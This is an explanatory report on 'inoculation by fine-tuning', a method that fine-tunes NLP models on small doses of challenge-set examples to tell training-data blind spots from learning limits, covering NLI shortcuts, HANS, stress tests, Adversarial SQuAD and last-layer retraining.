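# Inoculating models against blind spots with small amounts of challenging data, and where it fails

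## What challenge sets test, and the two explanations of failure

Inoculation by fine-tuning is a method for finding out why a machine-learning model that scores well on a standard test fails on a harder one. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) introduced it for language models in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They trained a finished model further on a small number of the examples it failed on, then checked whether the failure went away. Five of the six datasets in that first experiment came from one language task, natural language inference.

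### Training, test sets and generalisation

A neural network is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. The network produces an answer for a labelled example, and an algorithm measures how far the answer is from the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the error. Repeating this over hundreds of thousands of examples produces a working model. Fine-tuning continues this process on a model that has already been trained, usually with a smaller and more specific dataset.

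A high score on the training examples proves little, because a network can memorise them. Researchers therefore hold back part of their data as a test set. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduces a dataset of sentence pairs split into 550,152 for training, 10,000 for checking progress during development and 10,000 for the final test.

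Generalisation means success on examples that were not in the training data. It is easier when the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, and harder when they differ in some systematic way. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) describes a mild version of the harder case. Its dataset draws on ten genres of English, only five of which have training examples, and one of its two test sets uses only the other five. Models did almost as well on the new genres as on the familiar ones. The failures discussed in this report come from other kinds of systematic difference.

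### Natural language inference and the word-overlap shortcut

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The model chooses one of three labels. Bowman and colleagues used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" to illustrate the labels for the people who wrote their data.

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
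| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | It must be true if the premise is true |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | It might be true |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | It cannot be true of the same scene |

About 2,500 online workers wrote hypotheses in this way for photo captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) then introduced the broader MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs from the ten genres mentioned above. MultiNLI is usually the *original set* in this line of work, the standard dataset on which a model is first trained and tested.

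A model can do well on such a set without doing the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Its example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails when the cow is on a beach. Most of the training photographs showed cows on grass, so the classifier had learned to identify cows partly by the grass.

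The shortcut that matters most for natural language inference is word overlap, which means answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the example of the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the judge". A model might get this right either by working out who paid whom or by using the shortcut. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the shortcut still gives "entailment", which is now wrong.

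The crude rule usually gives the right answer in training. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples in MultiNLI that support it and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis (such as "I don't care" and "I care"), which makes them weaker evidence against the rule than they look. A model could fit them by adding a second crude rule about the word "not" and keeping the first.

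The imbalance probably arises because people write the examples under time pressure. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in the photo-caption dataset used only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones. They suspect that many workers produced entailed sentences by deleting words from the premise, which is quick and gives a correct example every time. Each pair is correct on its own, but the dataset has too few neutral and contradictory hypotheses that use only the premise's words.

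### Why researchers built challenge sets

A challenge set is a dataset built to probe one suspected weakness of models that do well on the original dataset. According to the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), language researchers used hand-built "test suites" in the 1990s, especially for machine translation, then largely dropped them for a couple of decades, perhaps because large statistical evaluations had replaced them. Test suites came back around 2017 because scores on ordinary test sets had become hard to interpret.

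Machine translation shows the difficulty. In *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) wrote 108 short English sentences that each need a particular change of structure in French, and had three bilingual speakers judge whether each system made the change. A neural system and an older phrase-based one differed by only 0.4 points on BLEU, the standard automatic score, but the neural system was ahead by 21% on the challenge set. Two phrase-based systems differed by a large 2.3 points on BLEU, but by only 1% on the challenge set. Isabelle and colleagues still wanted to keep ordinary test sets, since only those predict how a system will do on everyday text.

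In reading comprehension, researchers worried that high scores didn't reflect real understanding. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph in a question-answering test. For instance, they added a sentence about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in an invented "Champ Bowl" to a paragraph about the quarterback John Elway, and a leading model changed its answer from Elway to Dean. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one, fell from 75% to 36%. Human readers' scores fell by 13 points under the same procedure, and by only 3 when the added sentence was picked at random rather than for how much it lowered scores.

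Models can also score well on natural language inference tests without doing inference. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, with the premises hidden, and it still chose the right label for 67% of the photo-caption test and about 53% of MultiNLI. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%. When they re-scored stronger models on only the examples this classifier had missed, the best model's accuracy on the photo-caption data fell from 86.5% to 72.7%.

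In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) looked for specific weaknesses by sorting 100 errors that a leading model had made on MultiNLI by apparent cause. Word overlap accounted for 29% of the errors and negation words for 13%. They then automatically generated large test sets for the main causes. Some test a competence, such as handling antonyms or quantities, while others add distractions or spelling errors. One distraction test appends the phrase "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged but lowered the leading model's accuracy from 74.2% to 47.2%.

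Naik and colleagues called that last test "word overlap", but the name can mislead because, as McCoy and colleagues point out, adding "and true is true" to a hypothesis *lowers* its overlap with the premise. The test checks whether a model can ignore an irrelevant phrase. The judge-and-actor pairs, which have full overlap, check whether a model takes account of who did what. A model that passes one test may well fail the other. The 2019 inoculation experiment used the test with the added phrase.

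For the full-overlap kind, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs generated from sentence templates. Half are true entailments and half are not, so guessing would give 50%. They tested four models with good MultiNLI scores. The models were nearly always right on the true entailments, but their accuracy on the other half was below 10% in most cases. The strongest was BERT, a Google model trained on a huge amount of unlabelled text before fine-tuning on MultiNLI. It scored 0% on pairs whose sentences differ only by swapping subject and object. People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI (online workers got 76% right, linguists 97%), but the workers' errors fell about equally on both halves, whereas someone relying on overlap would err mostly on the non-entailments.

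These models are outdated, but recent papers still find signs of the shortcut. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training gets only 9.5% right on the overlap pairs that are not entailments, averaged over three runs that varied a great deal. The evidence for larger models is less direct. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) uses HANS as a diagnostic for LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MultiNLI. Most of the improvement from its training method is on the pairs that are not entailments, which suggests that the models were still weaker on those pairs. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did best on the inference datasets with the most overlap between premise and hypothesis. This is consistent with a shortcut, though those datasets may simply be easier. *Learning the Wrong Lessons*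 (2025) reports a different shortcut in current language models, a learned link between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject area, but did not test reasoning models. Machine-written data has not removed the source of the problem either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did well on pairs written by language models, as they had on pairs written by people.

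### Blind spot or learning limit

A low score on a challenge set shows that a model fails, but not why. Liu and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. A *training-data blind spot* means that the original dataset lacked examples of something the model could have learned. A *learning limit* means that the model can't learn what it needs even from suitable data, because of its architecture (the way its parts are arranged and connected) or the way it is trained.

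Someone who took every driving lesson in daylight may drive badly at night for either of two reasons. She may never have practised in the dark, in which case a few evening lessons will fix the problem, or she may have night blindness, which no number of lessons will fix. A passenger on her first night drive couldn't tell which. She may also lack practice and have somewhat weak night vision, in which case lessons will help only up to a point. Liu and colleagues likewise say that the two explanations of a model's failure are "not mutually exclusive".

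The HANS results contain a fairly clear example of each explanation. One of the four models, the Decomposable Attention model, ignores word order. Given the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer", it cannot distinguish the hypothesis "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors", so it must label them alike whatever data it is trained on. BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects looks more like a blind spot. Other researchers had already found that BERT does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that this information was most likely available inside the model, but that MultiNLI gave no clear indication of how to use it. This indirect argument makes it likely that BERT could learn the distinction, but doesn't show how many examples that would take.

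A third model suggests how the two causes can combine. SPINN, which processes sentences as grammatical trees, did markedly better than two of the other models on some parts of HANS after training on the same data. So MultiNLI contained some evidence against the shortcut, but too little for models without that built-in structure. Their failure can correctly be attributed to either the scarce evidence or a design poorly suited to learning from so little. Geirhos and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which a network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons after training on images where each shape appears only in certain corners. A plain network learns to tell them apart by position. Placing the shapes at random during training would prevent this, as would using a convolutional network, whose design rules out a rule based on position.

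The distinction matters because a blind spot calls for more varied training data, while a learning limit calls for a different model or training method. Researchers who mistake a learning limit for a blind spot would waste money collecting examples. Those who make the opposite mistake might redesign a model that needed only a few hundred sentences of a kind missing from its training data.

Even when changing the training data can fix a failure, simply adding more may not be enough. Geirhos and colleagues note that very large datasets still contain plenty of shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting the examples that were too easy, but saw that this can create new cues. For example, if every contradiction containing the word "no" is removed, "no" becomes a sign that the label is something else. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports a similar problem. The first in a series of corrections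 lowered a model's HANS score from 59.0 to 56.6, and the score rose to 62.3 only after later corrections were added.

The direct way to separate the two causes is to train the model on some of the missing examples and test it again, which is the idea behind inoculation by fine-tuning. (*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposes an unrelated method, which adds to the training data an instruction asking for an unwanted trait, so that the model shows less of the trait once the instruction is removed.) What the result proves is open to dispute, and there are three views to consider. The first is that most failures on challenge sets come from gaps in the training data, which a modest number of suitable examples will fill. The second, more sceptical view is that the examples teach the model the challenge set's templates and stock phrases rather than the skill the set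 was meant to test. The third is that some failures are limits of the learner and will persist with any reasonable supply of examples.

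## The 2019 inoculation experiment and its three outcomes

Liu and colleagues compare their method to vaccination, with the model as the patient and a small number of challenge examples as the pathogen. A failure that this treatment fixes has different implications from one that it doesn't, and they wanted to know which kind each challenge set had exposed. They tested the method on six challenge sets and four models.

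### The procedure

The method needs an original dataset and a challenge dataset, each with a training part and a test part. The training part of the challenge dataset can be small. The steps are:

1. Train the model on the original training set in the usual way.
2. Measure its score on the original test set and on the challenge test set. The second score should be considerably lower.
3. Continue training the same model on a small number of challenge examples. This number is the *dose*, written k.
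4. Stop when the score on the original development set, the part held back for checking progress, has not improved for five passes through the training examples.
5. Measure both test scores again, and repeat with other doses.

The stopping rule in step 4 uses the original development set for two reasons. Checking progress on challenge examples would use up more of them, making the true dose larger than the reported one. The rule also shows whether the model is completely forgetting its original task. However, it may make training very short. A model already trained on its original task has little room to improve on it, so training may well stop soon after the fifth pass. At that point, a model on a dose of 100 has processed only about 500 examples, counting repeats.

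Liu and colleagues used nested doses of up to 1,000 examples, so the 5 examples in a very small dose are also among the 100 in a larger one, and those 100 are among the full 1,000. If the score rises between 100 and 1,000 examples, the additional 900 examples caused the rise, rather than a luckier draw. But all the results for a challenge set depend on the same random draw of 1,000.

### Measuring how much of the gap closes

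The *performance gap* is the model's score on the original test set minus its score on the challenge test set, both measured before inoculation. Liu and colleagues report how much of this gap inoculation closes. If O is the score on the original test set, C is the score on the challenge test set, and the subscript is the dose, then

share of the gap closed = (Cₖ − C₀) / (O₀ − C₀)

The numerator is the improvement on the challenge set. The denominator is the initial gap between the model's scores on the original set and the challenge set. In each of the following invented examples, the model starts with 80% on the original set and 50% on the challenge set, so the denominator is 30 points.

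| Invented case | Original score after inoculation | Challenge score after inoculation | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1: the gap closes | 79 | 77 | 27/30 = 90% |
| Outcome 2: nothing changes | 80 | 51 | 1/30 = 3% |
| Outcome 3: the original score falls | 65 | 80 | 30/30 = 100% |

The model that loses 15 points on its original task has the highest share in the table, because the formula leaves out the score on that task after inoculation. The share therefore means little unless that score is reported beside it.

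Liu and colleagues interpret a closed gap (Outcome 1) as evidence that the original dataset lacked diversity and that the challenge set did not reveal a weakness in this type of model. When neither score changes (Outcome 2), they conclude that the model has a "fundamental weakness" because it could not adapt even after training on examples of what it would be tested on.

Outcome 3 is a fall in the original score, whether or not the challenge score improves. The paper suggests, more tentatively than for the other outcomes, that fine-tuning has moved the model towards data that somehow contradict the original data, perhaps because the labels occur in different proportions or because one dataset contains cues that the other lacks. It sets no numerical thresholds for any of the outcomes and says that results that fall between them need deeper analysis.

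### The four models

Two of the models do natural language inference and two answer questions about a paragraph.

*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) started from the idea that inference is often a matter of matching words. Suppose the premise is that Bob is in his room but cannot sleep because of the thunder and lightning. "Bob is awake" follows because "awake" matches "cannot sleep", and "It is sunny outside" contradicts the premise because "sunny" clashes with "thunder and lightning".

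Their model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. For each word in one sentence, it averages the word vectors in the other sentence, giving the most relevant words the most weight. This weighting is called attention. A small network then compares each word with its average and produces a comparison vector. The model adds up the comparison vectors for each sentence, and a classifier uses the two sums to choose a label. The model ignores word order because a sum is the same in any order. It still scored 86.3% on the photo-caption dataset, matching much larger models.

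ESIM, the other inference model, takes word order into account. Chen, Ling and colleagues introduced it in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016). They built it around the LSTM, a network that processes a sentence one word at a time while updating a memory of what came before. One LSTM runs through each sentence in both directions, so each word's vector reflects its context. ESIM then matches up words across the sentences as the decomposable attention model does, and a second LSTM processes the comparisons in order. ESIM takes the average and maximum of the results instead of their sum, because Chen and colleagues thought a sum could be too sensitive to sentence length. ESIM scored 88.0% on the photo-caption data.

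*Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016) introduced BiDAF, one of the question-answering models. It combines information about characters, whole words and context, and uses attention to relate the question to the paragraph in both directions. It then picks where the answer starts and ends in the paragraph. QANet (Yu et al., 2018) performs the same task using convolution, which processes a few neighbouring words at a time, and self-attention, which relates every word in a text to every other.

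### The six challenge sets

Liu and colleagues used five of the six stress tests that Naik and colleagues had built for natural language inference. They added the question-answering test that Jia and Liang had built from SQuAD, a dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

| Challenge set | How its builders made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Added "and true is true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true" |
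| Negation | Added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true" |
| Length mismatch | Added "and true is true" to the premise five times | The premise about the country's history becomes 20 words longer |
| Spelling errors | Misspelt one word | "I have disobeyed your ordets" |
| Numerical reasoning | Wrote new pairs from algebra problems | If Tim has 350 pounds of cement, he "has less than 750 pounds" |
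| Adversarial SQuAD | Added a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph | "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution" |

The first three sets use "and" to add phrases such as "true is true" to a sentence. These phrases are always true, so they do not change what the sentence claims. The relation between premise and hypothesis stays the same, which let Naik and colleagues alter every pair in the MultiNLI development set and keep its label. Because the added phrases are odd, they asked three people to label some of the altered pairs. These labels matched the official ones 91% of the time on word overlap and 85% on length mismatch, which is about the usual level of agreement on ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

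For the spelling set, a program either swapped two neighbouring letters in a randomly chosen word or replaced a letter with one beside it on the keyboard. For example, replacing the second "r" in "orders" with a "t" gives "ordets".

### Where 100 examples were enough

ESIM and the decomposable attention model both closed the gap quickly on word overlap and negation. On each set, ESIM closed over 90% of it with only 100 examples, equal to less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training set, and its MultiNLI score stayed high. Liu and colleagues conclude that these two sets are hard because of easily filled gaps in the training data, and that they don't reveal an inability to capture meaning.

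So few examples probably couldn't have repaired a serious defect in either model, so a blind spot in the training data is the natural explanation. But the two results are less independent than they look, because the negation and word overlap sets are probably two versions of one test. Naik and colleagues designed the negation set on the theory that words like "not" push models towards "contradiction", but when they examined the errors, they found that wrong "neutral" answers had become more common and wrong "contradiction" answers had not. Wrong "neutral" answers also rose on the word overlap set, from 33–39% of all errors to 74–86% for five of their six models. In both sets, the added phrase puts words into the hypothesis that aren't in the premise, and the models seem to treat this as a sign that the hypothesis doesn't follow.

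The test is also narrow. The same phrase appears in every inoculation and test example, so a model can recover by learning to ignore four or five particular words. The scores don't measure whether it would also ignore an irrelevant phrase it had never seen.

### Where fine-tuning made little difference

Neither inference model closed much of the gap on the spelling-error and length-mismatch sets, and neither lost accuracy on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues treat both sets as evidence of weaknesses in the models.

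An obvious explanation for the spelling result is how the decomposable attention model represents words. It looks up a pretrained vector for each word in its vocabulary and assigns any other word one of 100 random vectors. Neither kind of vector changes during training, so "ordets" has no more in common with "orders" than with any other word. Training on other misspellings can at best teach the model to do without the misspelt word.

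If this were the whole problem, a model with access to the letters should do better. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding a network to ESIM that processes each word character by character. The new model showed much the same trend as ordinary ESIM, so they concluded that the weakness goes beyond how the model represents words. Their test does not rule out a simpler explanation. Access to letters only helps a model that has learned how misspelt words relate to correct ones. MultiNLI contains some misspellings, but perhaps too few to teach this, and 1,000 more examples may not be enough either, because misspellings vary from one example to the next, unlike the fixed phrase "and true is true".

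Naik and colleagues' results give some independent support to the idea that a model's design matters here. Their six models all learned from MultiNLI, but the spelling set lowered their accuracy by anywhere from 3 points for the simplest model to 23 for the one with the best original score. Some of the models that lost little accuracy had access to letters, but others used only whole words. Naik and colleagues suggest that the whole-word models were helped by averaging or adding up information from all the words in a sentence, which dilutes the effect of a single misspelled word. So a model's design can make misspellings much less harmful even if the model hasn't learned to read them.

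Length mismatch provides weaker evidence about why models fail, because ESIM barely failed on it. Liu and colleagues point out that, before any inoculation, ESIM's score on this set was only 2.5% below its score on the original test set. If that means 2.5 percentage points, a one-point change in the challenge score would change the share of the gap closed by 40 percentage points.

The finding therefore rests mainly on the decomposable attention model, whose design plausibly explains its difficulty. It adds up one comparison vector for every word, so 20 extra words in the premise add 20 extra terms to the sum. Chen and colleagues used averages and maximums in ESIM to avoid this sensitivity to length, which may be why ESIM lost so little. Even so, "fundamental" may be too strong a word. The network that compares words could in principle learn to output values close to zero for "true" and "is"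 when they are irrelevant, which would leave the sum almost unchanged. It did not learn this from up to 1,000 examples under the experiment's training settings.

### Numerical reasoning without arithmetic

On the numerical reasoning set, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and the decomposable attention model did so with 750, though both became substantially worse at MultiNLI. Naik and colleagues had found that none of their six models did better than guessing on this set, and had concluded that the models did not reason about quantities at all. Liu and colleagues thought it unlikely that a model could learn to do so from so few examples, and looked for another explanation in how the dataset was made.

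Naik and colleagues began with a collection of algebra word problems. They discarded the complicated ones, split the rest into sentences, and kept about 2,500 sentences that contained both a number and a name. Each became the premise for three hypotheses, which a program wrote by fixed rules:

- **Entailment:** change a number in the premise and put "more than" or "less than" in front of it, whichever makes the statement true. If Tim has 350 pounds of cement, he has less than 750 pounds.
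- **Contradiction:** either change a number and add nothing, or keep the number and put "more than" or "less than" in front of it. If Tim has 350 pounds, he does not have less than 350 pounds.
- **Neutral:** take an entailed pair and swap its two sentences. If Tim has less than 750 pounds, he may or may not have 350.

Naik and colleagues had three annotators check 100 of the pairs, and at least two of the three considered 98% of them trivial for a human. But the rules that generated the pairs also made most of the labels predictable from the position of "more than" or "less than". Liu and colleagues wrote three rules of their own that use only this position and applied them to all 7,596 pairs.

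| Where "more than" or "less than" appears | Number of pairs | Label assigned | Number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither sentence | 1,235 | Contradiction | 1,235 |
| In the hypothesis | 2,664 | Neutral | 2,532 |
| In the premise only | 3,697 | Entailment | 2,466 |
| All pairs | 7,596 | | 6,233 (82%) |

Guessing would give 33%. (Liu and colleagues seem to have the two sentences the wrong way round in these rules, or else the data file did. By Naik and colleagues' recipe, the phrase should be in the hypothesis of an entailed pair, as it is in the cement example, and in the premise of a neutral one. Exchanging "premise" and "hypothesis" in the table makes the counts fit the recipe, and the total stays at 82%.)

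Correcting most of the remaining errors would not require arithmetic either. Of the 1,363 pairs that the rules get wrong, 1,231 are contradictions that they label as entailments. According to the recipe, these contradictions keep the number from the other sentence, while entailed pairs always change it. A fourth rule could therefore separate most of them by checking whether the two numbers are identical. It would not need to work out which number is larger, because the recipe never produces a pair with a changed number and the wrong choice of "more than" or "less than".

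A high score on this set after inoculation is therefore not evidence that a model can reason about quantities. ESIM may have learned these rules instead, since they are far easier to pick up from 100 examples than arithmetic is, but confirming that would take a test with the giveaway removed.

Liu and colleagues conclude that when a model quickly masters a challenge set but gets worse at its original task (Outcome 3), the set probably tests one specific aspect of a skill and not its full breadth. This is convincing for numerical reasoning, but narrowness can't explain why Outcome 3 differs from Outcome 1, since the word overlap and negation sets are at least as narrow. The difference more likely depends on whether the new rule interferes with the original task. A model can ignore "and true is true" without getting worse at that task, because the phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text.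 "More than" and "less than" do occur in MultiNLI, and according to Naik and colleagues, its writers often used them to produce contradictions. A model that has learned to link these phrases with other labels could well make new mistakes there.

### Adversarial SQuAD

Jia and Liang produced their distracting sentences in four steps. A program first changed the question so that the original answer no longer fit. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution. The program then chose a fake answer of a suitable type, here "Central Park", and used about 50 hand-written rules to combine the changed question and fake answer into a statement. Finally, online workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that answered the original question.

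The added sentences mislead models because they share many words with the question. In 96.6% of cases where a model changed from a right answer to a wrong one, it took the wrong answer from the added sentence. In their main test, Jia and Liang tried several sentences on each model and kept the most damaging one. Liu and colleagues instead used the same added sentences for every model.

With 400 of these examples, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap but lost 7% on the original SQuAD questions. QANet showed a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues don't list the underlying scores, but Jia and Liang reported that BiDAF scored 75.5 on ordinary questions and 45.7 when the program added one randomly chosen distracting sentence. If Liu and colleagues' version started from similar scores, inoculation would have raised the challenge score to about 64 and lowered the original score to about 70.

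This result belongs to Outcome 3 because of the damage, but the partial recovery is just as ambiguous. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models exploited the distracting sentence always coming last, and Jia and Liang had already seen a retrained BiDAF fail when they altered the distractions. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) returned to the question on the grounds that the 2019 study had concentrated on natural language inference and offered only limited insight into question answering.

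### Weak points in the design

The method doesn't work when nearly all the challenge examples have the same label. Naik and colleagues' sixth stress test pairs sentences that differ by an antonym, such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", and labels every pair "contradiction". A model fine-tuned on these pairs could get a perfect score by always answering "contradiction". Its accuracy on MultiNLI would then fall to about a third, which would look like an extreme case of Outcome 3, but we would learn nothing about how the model handles antonyms. Liu and colleagues left this set out of their main experiment for that reason. Balanced labels don't rule out the problem, and they make it harder to spot. The numerical reasoning set has exactly 2,532 examples of each label, yet a model can still do well on it without reasoning about numbers.

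Another concern is how Liu and colleagues chose the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They tried several rates for every dose and reported the one with the best challenge score. They do not mention using separate challenge examples to choose the rate, so they may well have chosen it on the same test examples they used for the final score. That would make the reported recoveries somewhat too high. The effect is probably minor where a model recovered over 90% of a large gap. Reporting the best rate also makes the failures on spelling errors and length mismatch more convincing, since even that rate didn't help.

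The choice of learning rate matters more for the damage to the original task, because the rate was chosen for the best challenge score, regardless of the original score. A lower rate might have improved numerical reasoning or Adversarial SQuAD almost as much with much less damage. Some of the Outcome 3 results would then be due as much to the selection rule as to a conflict between the datasets. The scores for the other learning rates would help to settle this.

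The range of models is also too small to support conclusions about whole families of them. Liu and colleagues tested two models per task and found similar trends in each pair, but the two inference models, ESIM and the decomposable attention model, both rely on matching words across the two sentences. Most of the models that Naik and colleagues tested first turn each sentence into a single vector, and might have responded differently. Liu and colleagues repeated the inference experiments with versions of their two models tuned on a different part of MultiNLI and got similar results, which shows that the findings are stable for those designs but not that they apply to others.

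Unlike BERT, none of the four models had been pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied the procedure to RoBERTa, which had been, using 100 to 300 examples of reasoning about tables. RoBERTa also improved on the challenge examples but did worse on its original test sets.

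## The view that most failures are gaps in the training data

In the 2019 experiment, 100 examples were enough for ESIM to close over 90% of its performance gap on word overlap. On this view, they were enough because the model could already do most of what the challenge set required and only lacked examples showing that the task called for it.

### Why a few examples can be enough

A neural network converts its input into an internal representation, a list of numbers from which its last layer computes the answer. A *feature* is a property of the input that this representation encodes and that later layers can use. Suppose a model's representation encodes two features of a sentence pair: whether the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, and whether the two sentences agree about who did what to whom. Either feature gives the right answer on most of the high-overlap pairs in MultiNLI,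 so training on them does little to favor the second. Training on a pair such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" does favor the second, because the two features predict different labels.

A standard result in learning theory shows how much easier it is to choose between two rules than among many. Suppose a learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is always right, and keeps only the rules that fit every example it has seen. A bad rule, meaning one that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases, has a chance of less than 1 − ε of fitting a random example. Its chance of fitting m random examples is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If the list H contains |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule survives is therefore less than |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

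m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Setting both ε and δ to 0.05 gives a 95% chance that every surviving rule is right at least 95% of the time. For a learner with two candidate rules, this takes 20 × (0.69 + 3.00), or about 74 examples. For a learner that must settle 1,000 independent yes-or-no choices, and so has 2^1000 candidates, it takes 20 × (693 + 3), or about 13,900. A dose of 100 examples is therefore enough for the first learner but comes with no such guarantee for the second.

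This is only an illustration, because neural networks don't keep a list of rules and cross them off. A learner that dropped every rule at its first mistake would have dropped the word-overlap shortcut early in training, at one of the 261 MultiNLI examples that contradict it. Training a network instead reduces its average error, and 261 exceptions among hundreds of thousands of examples hardly affect that average. Inoculation's effect may come partly from changing these proportions, since the model then trains only on challenge examples.

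Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive a formula that is closer to how a classifier works. They consider yes-or-no questions about texts that contain both relevant content and a shortcut. For example, a model might have to work out someone's occupation from a biography whose pronouns reveal the person's gender. Write s for the value of the shortcut, which here is the gender. If the classifier has matched its training data perfectly, and the content and the shortcut are independent among texts with the same label, then

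log-odds of "yes" = log-odds of "yes" from the content alone + λ(s)

where λ(s) = ln[P(s | yes) / P(s | no)], and the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the surgeons in the training data are men and 90% of the people in other occupations are women. Then λ is about 2.2 for a man and −2.2 for a woman. If the content of a woman's biography makes it 70% likely that she is a surgeon, the classifier gives a probability of 21% and misclassifies her, even though it uses the content correctly.

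The only thing wrong with this classifier is λ, which is a single number for each value of the shortcut. Correcting one or two numbers should take far fewer examples than learning to recognise surgeons. But the formula assumes that real models have learned the right feature as well as the shortcut, which is what supporters of the view most need to show.

### Retraining only the last layer

One way to check is to replace the network's last layer and train only the new one, using data in which the shortcut doesn't work. The last layer can only weigh the features it receives, so if the new one fixes the failure, the rest of the network must already have encoded something close to the right feature.

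Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tried this on two image datasets and two text datasets. Their main example is Waterbirds, a set of images that each show a waterbird or a landbird against a background of land or water. The task is to identify the type of bird, and the background matches it in 95% of the 4,795 training images. A network with ordinary training got 98.1% right on average, but only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations. Replacing its last layer with one trained on about 500 images, split equally among the four combinations, raised accuracy on the worst combination to 92.9%.

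| Dataset and task | Shortcut | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (inference) | Negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mention of a social group | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

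The averages fall because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works. A model that stops using the background loses some accuracy on examples where the background would have predicted the right label.

The gain is smallest on MultiNLI, even though each balanced training set had about 3,700 sentence pairs. Group DRO, an established method that trains the entire network with extra weight on whichever group is doing worst, raised the worst group's accuracy to 77.7%. Retraining only the last layer achieved about three-quarters of that improvement. The rest may depend on features that ordinary training had not fully formed.

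More surprisingly, the right feature can be present even when nothing in the training data required it. Kirichenko and colleagues removed every image with a mismatched background from the Waterbirds training set, leaving no waterbirds on land. A network trained on this set scored only 31.9% on its worst group, but a new last layer raised this to 89.9%, so the network had already encoded enough about waterbirds to recognise them on land.

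The network's earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, probably explains most of this success. A network trained on ImageNet and never on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new last layer, while one trained on Waterbirds without ImageNet reached only 53.9%. When Kirichenko and colleagues used the small balanced set to train every layer from scratch, the worst group scored 35.6%, which suggests that a few hundred images are enough to change how much weight a network gives to its existing features but too few to teach it those features.

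Another of their experiments shows when a network fails to learn the right feature. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half, and the task was to recognise the vehicle. When the digit predicted the vehicle perfectly in training, a new last layer recovered the vehicle only about as well as one added to a network that had seen only digits, which reached 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the digit predicted the vehicle correctly in 99% of the training images, the network encoded the vehicle well. So rare exceptions can be enough for a network to learn a feature, even if they don't make the network rely on it.

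### Missing representations and missed connections

In language, the corresponding question is whether BERT failed on HANS because it couldn't represent sentence structure or because it represented it but didn't use it. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, call the first possibility the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis and the second the Missed Connection Hypothesis. If BERT has only missed a connection, a few examples of one grammatical construction should also improve its answers on others. If it lacks the representation, it will need many examples of each construction, and learning one will do little for the next.

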